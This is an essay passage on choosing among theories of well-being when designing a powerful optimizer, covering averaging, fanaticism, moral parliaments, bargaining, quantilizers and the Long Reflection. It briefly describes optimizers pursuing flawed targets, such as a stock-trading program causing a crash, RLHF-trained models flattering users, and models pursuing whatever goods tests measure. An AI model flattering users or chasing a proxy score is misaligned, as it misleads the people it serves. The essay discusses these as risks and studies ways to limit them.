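The table shows a choice with invented numbers. A designer thinks hedonism has a 50 percent chance of being true, desire theory 30 percent and an objective-list theory 20 percent. She can bring about one of four futures, and a supporter of each theory has rated all four. To get a future's expected score, she multiplies each theory's rating of it by the chance she gives that theory, then adds the results.

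| Future | Hedonist (50%) | Desire theorist (30%) | Objective-list theorist (20%) | Expected score | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 100 | 0 | 5 | 51 | 0 |
| Satisfied desires | 10 | 100 | 20 | 39 | 10 |
| Knowledge and achievement | 5 | 15 | 100 | 27 | 5 |
| Mixed | 70 | 65 | 60 | 66.5 | 60 |

The designer could simply choose bliss because she finds hedonism most likely, but she would have an even chance of producing a nearly worthless future. Her choice would also depend on how she counts theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gives the example of someone who is 90 percent sure of utilitarianism, divided evenly among ten versions of it, and 10 percent sure of egoism. If each version counts as a separate theory, egoism is the most likely. Similarly, if our designer divides her 50 percent confidence in hedonism evenly between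 a sensory and an attitudinal version, desire theory becomes the most likely at 30 percent, although she is as confident in hedonism as before.

Averaging avoids this problem because splitting hedonism into two versions with the same ratings doesn't change the total. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a method of this kind, arguing that we should treat uncertainty about morality much as a sensible gambler treats uncertainty about facts. With averaging, the designer in the example would choose the mixed future.

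That result depends on the three theorists using comparable scales. If the hedonist multiplied all his ratings by 3, their order and relative gaps would stay the same, but bliss would have an expected score of 151 and the mixed future 136.5, so the designer would choose bliss. Any multiplier above about 2 has this effect. Comparing scores across theories therefore requires an exchange rate, but unlike with currencies, no market sets one.

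The hedonist might also think that bliss is vastly better than the other futures. If he rates it 10,000 and keeps his other ratings the same, its expected score is 5,001. Bliss would win even if the designer gave hedonism a 1 percent chance of being true, desire theory 59 percent and the objective-list theory 40 percent, because its expected score would be 102 and the next best future's would be 67. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A theory that the designer thinks is very unlikely can determine the choice if its supporters claim that enough is at stake.

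One remedy is to put every theory on the same range, for example by setting its worst available outcome to 0 and its best to 100. Hedonism then can't dominate the choice when we give it a 1 percent probability, because it contributes at most one point. It still can at 50 percent, because the mixed future scores less than 1 on hedonism's new scale, and bliss wins by about 50 to 31. This seems reasonable if hedonism is that likely and the mixed future is that poor by its standard. So the mixed future wins in the original example only because all three theories rate it fairly highly.

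Moorhouse and MacAskill object to methods that set a theory's scale by its best and worst available outcomes. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under such a method, anyone who thought value had no limit would have had to cut that view's weight in their decisions by a factor of a billion on learning this, which seems absurd.

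The paper then compares three ways of putting the views' scores on a common scale, using two plans as a test. The cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia. The ambitious plan has a 70 percent chance of the best future but a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. Giving every view the same gap in value between extinction and the best future strongly favors the cautious plan. Giving every view's scores the same spread favors it slightly. Comparing the views in pairs, by asking what they agree about, strongly favors the ambitious plan.

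### Vetoes, votes and bargains

The designer could instead choose the future whose lowest rating from any theorist is highest. In the table this is again the mixed future, whose lowest rating is 60. She would choose it even if all three theorists rated it only 35, but an average would then reject it whatever her credences and exchange rates. Newberry and Ord object that averaging so rarely recommends a compromise. But if she can divide resources among the three specialized futures, she can get a rating of about 39 from each theorist, so averaging is right to reject a future rated 35 in that case.

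Choosing by the worst rating ignores how likely each theory is. Suppose the designer gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to the theory that only hard-won goods benefit anyone, and its supporter rates the mixed future 0. The mixed future now has the same worst rating as bliss. The rule also works only if the ratings are on comparable scales, because someone who rates everything low will usually give the worst rating.

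Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's 2006 idea of a "moral parliament". The designer imagines 100 delegates, 50 for hedonism, 30 for desire theory and 20 for the objective list, who negotiate and then vote. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large group has a reason to bargain with a small one. The designer in fact adopts whichever option gets the most votes, which avoids the risk of drawing an option that hardly anyone supports.

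If each group voted for its own favorite, the lottery over those favorites would be worth 54 to the hedonists, 33 to the desire theorists and 28.5 to the objective-list theorists, each on their own scale. The mixed future is worth 70, 65 and 60 to them, so they should all vote for it. Multiplying every hedonist rating by 3 would not change this, because the delegates never compare their scales. A delegate for a theory with 1 percent credence still has one vote, however much she thinks is at stake. But if the hedonists raise only their rating for bliss, to 10,000, their half of the parliament will reject the mixed future.

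The main theoretical problem is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the delegates split into three equal groups. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. An optimizer that changed people's lives one vote at a time could switch among the three options forever. A single vote on all future decisions would prevent this, but nobody could work out how the delegates would vote.

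If the designer can divide her resources, she may not need to choose a single theory. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe a donor, Jane, who is torn between funding deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens nearby. They think she should split her money in proportion to her confidence in the theories behind each option. Some large philanthropists already do something similar. On this approach, our designer would spend half her budget on pleasure, 30 percent on satisfying desires and 20 percent on objective goods.

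Some choices can't be split, such as whether one person goes into the tank for life. Splitting can also be self-defeating. In another of the paper's cases, Jane is undecided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and a theory on which creating anyone is bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility program and half to a contraception program, the effects cancel out. Supporters of both theories would prefer her to spend all the money on malaria nets. The same could happen with well-being if one program made people more ambitious while another taught them to be content with less.

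Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the theories' imaginary representatives trade. Each one owns a share of the budget and can spend it alone, but will make a deal that leaves her better off. Where several deals are possible, they use a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of everyone's gains. If a split budget produces each future in proportion, the representatives can get 54, 33 and 28.5 without a deal, as in the parliament's lottery. The mixed future then has a product of gains of

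$$(70-54)\times(65-33)\times(60-28.5) = 16{,}128,$$

while every other future in the table leaves somebody worse off than having no deal. Changing a theorist's scale multiplies all the products by the same number, so the best deal stays the same. If the hedonist rates bliss at 10,000, he refuses to trade, and half the budget goes to bliss. Averaging would give him everything. That makes bargaining a good safeguard against fussy theories, although a hedonist who is right will regard the other half as wasted.

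With bargaining, as with the parliament, it is hard to know how many decisions to take together. Someone who cares little about today's choice might give way in return for a concession on one that matters more to her, but only if both are negotiated at the same time.

### Staying where the theories agree

The designer could also make only the changes that all three theorists favor. This requires neither credences nor a common scale. If people now score 40 on all three theories, she can move to the mixed future but not to any of the others. Forethought imagines supporters of two views each listing improvements in order of priority. Both lists begin in much the same way, with easily cured diseases and extreme poverty, but the two sides eventually run out of improvements they agree on. After that, pursuing one side's best future rules out the other's.

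A hedonist may say that stopping where the theories diverge gives up nearly all the achievable good. On the unbounded view in one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future. If all three theories value it that little, backing the most likely theory gives the designer a 50 percent chance of the best future, while pursuing only what the theories agree on gives her almost nothing. The rule also gives every theorist a veto, so people could be stuck in a poor situation because each way out is slightly worse according to some theory.

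One reason to stop where the theories diverge is that most people are still far from that point. They lack things that all three theorists would give them, and the designer can supply those while she puts off the dispute. Stopping is also easier to reverse, since a society that stays with ordinary good lives for fifty years can still choose bliss afterward, but one that has replaced its people with happiness machines may not be able to go back.

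Much of the case for fussiness also comes from the size of the universe, which has little to do with how well one life goes. Suppose Ruth could choose between a long, healthy life with her sister, her novel and no insomnia, and a coin toss between the best life anyone could give her and dying tonight. Most people would probably refuse the toss, which implies that the ordinary good life is worth more than half as much as the best one. They may be failing to imagine how good the best life is, but they do understand the ordinary one, and their intuition suggests that any one person would lose less than half of what was possible by staying within the agreement. The loss from unused galaxies could be much greater, though the designer can avoid most of it by keeping the galaxies available.

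### Searching less hard

A designer with an imperfect target can limit how hard the optimizer pursues it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for this purpose. The announcement of her work, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a range of actions that people trust, with a probability for each, and a ranking of those actions by the target. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, such as the best tenth when $q = 0.1$. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that a quantilizer with $q = 0$ is an ordinary maximizer.

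Picking at random from the top-ranked actions limits the damage a bad target can do. Suppose one in 10,000 of the trusted actions would be disastrous. At worst, all the disastrous ones are in the top tenth, where they make up one in 1,000. In general, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction $q$ multiplies the chance of disaster by at most $1/q$, however badly the designer chose the target.

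For well-being, the trusted range could be the kinds of life people have already lived. If the quantilizer picks from the most pleasant tenth, and pleasure and desire satisfaction correlate at 0.71 as in Margolis and colleagues' data, the lives it picks will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for pleasure and 1.25 for desire satisfaction. It will never pick the tank, because nobody has lived in one. Cross and colleagues showed that harmful targets can pass strict tests, and they suggest limiting optimization in ways like this so that safety doesn't depend on the tests alone.

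The trusted range is the weak point. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly, and suggests training a model on what people actually do. But people do terrible things, and a model that imitates them will include some of those. A reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Small risks also add up. If each choice independently has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, a thousand choices carry a 63 percent chance of at least one. And a quantilizer that keeps to the lives people have lived can't discover a better kind of life, so the hedonist's complaint about forgone good applies here too.

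### Postponing what can't be undone

A reader who commented on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* hopes that decent people in control of advanced AI would allow something like the philosopher Toby Ord's Long Reflection. The Long Reflection is a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction, thinks carefully before doing anything irreversible.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the designer is to learn which theory is true. Suppose she can bring about the mixed future now, which has an expected score of 66.5, or wait and lose a tenth of all value. If she learns which theory is true, she will choose that theory's favorite future, which scores 100. Otherwise she will choose the mixed future anyway. Waiting is better if her chance of finding out is more than about 22 percent. A smaller loss lowers this threshold, and if waiting loses nothing, she should always wait.

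Nobody knows how likely people are to agree, even after reflecting for a very long time, and there may be no answer for some extreme lives. Waiting also has dangers. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation with enough power might lock in its unreflective values, and that a society obsessed with avoiding moral error could become so overbearing that it stifles the freedom and openness that moral progress needs.

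Cosmos Institute's essay gives a reason to doubt that thinking alone would be enough. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people differ in what makes them flourish and find out what suits them through "experiments in living". If that is right, a good period of reflection would let people try unusual lives through small experiments that they could reverse. Ruth could try a mood implant for a month while her sister watched for changes Ruth hadn't noticed. Ruth's report would be better evidence than an argument about what implants must be like, though it would carry less weight if the implant had made her unable to regret it.

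### What AI developers do and what researchers propose

AI developers already train systems on judgments about what is good for users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. As a welfare target, this is close to a simple desire theory, because it counts what people want when they see the answers, whether or not they are well informed. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

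Developers also use written principles. A model can learn to criticize and revise its answers according to a "constitution", or to follow a specification that sets out its aims and how to handle conflicts between them. Laukkonen and colleagues note that such documents could encourage virtues, but think current ones focus more on preventing harm. Preventing harm is a sensible place to start when the theories of well-being disagree, since hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists would all oppose helping someone make a poison. But it doesn't settle whether a model should encourage Ruth to finish her novel or to be happy without it.

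In their own proposal, positive alignment, they sort theories of well-being into four families (hedonism, desire theories, objective list theories and perfectionism) and decline to choose among them. They argue that the elements support one another, since virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

This is a good description of ordinary lives, but it relies on links that a powerful optimizer could break. Laukkonen and colleagues leave it mostly to users and their communities to settle the resulting conflicts. Users could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions or one that holds them to their long-term aims. Laukkonen and colleagues compare the second kind to a doctor or lawyer, whose client wants expert judgment but keeps the final say. They don't assume that human aims would converge, unlike Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*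 (2004), which would have a superintelligent AI act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

Leaving the choice to users seems right for an assistant that gives advice, but it protects them less from a system that can change what they want. Laukkonen and colleagues also want developers to build definitions of flourishing into the tests they use to evaluate models. If developers then train models to do well on those tests, the scores will become a welfare target, and the models will pursue whichever goods the tests measure.
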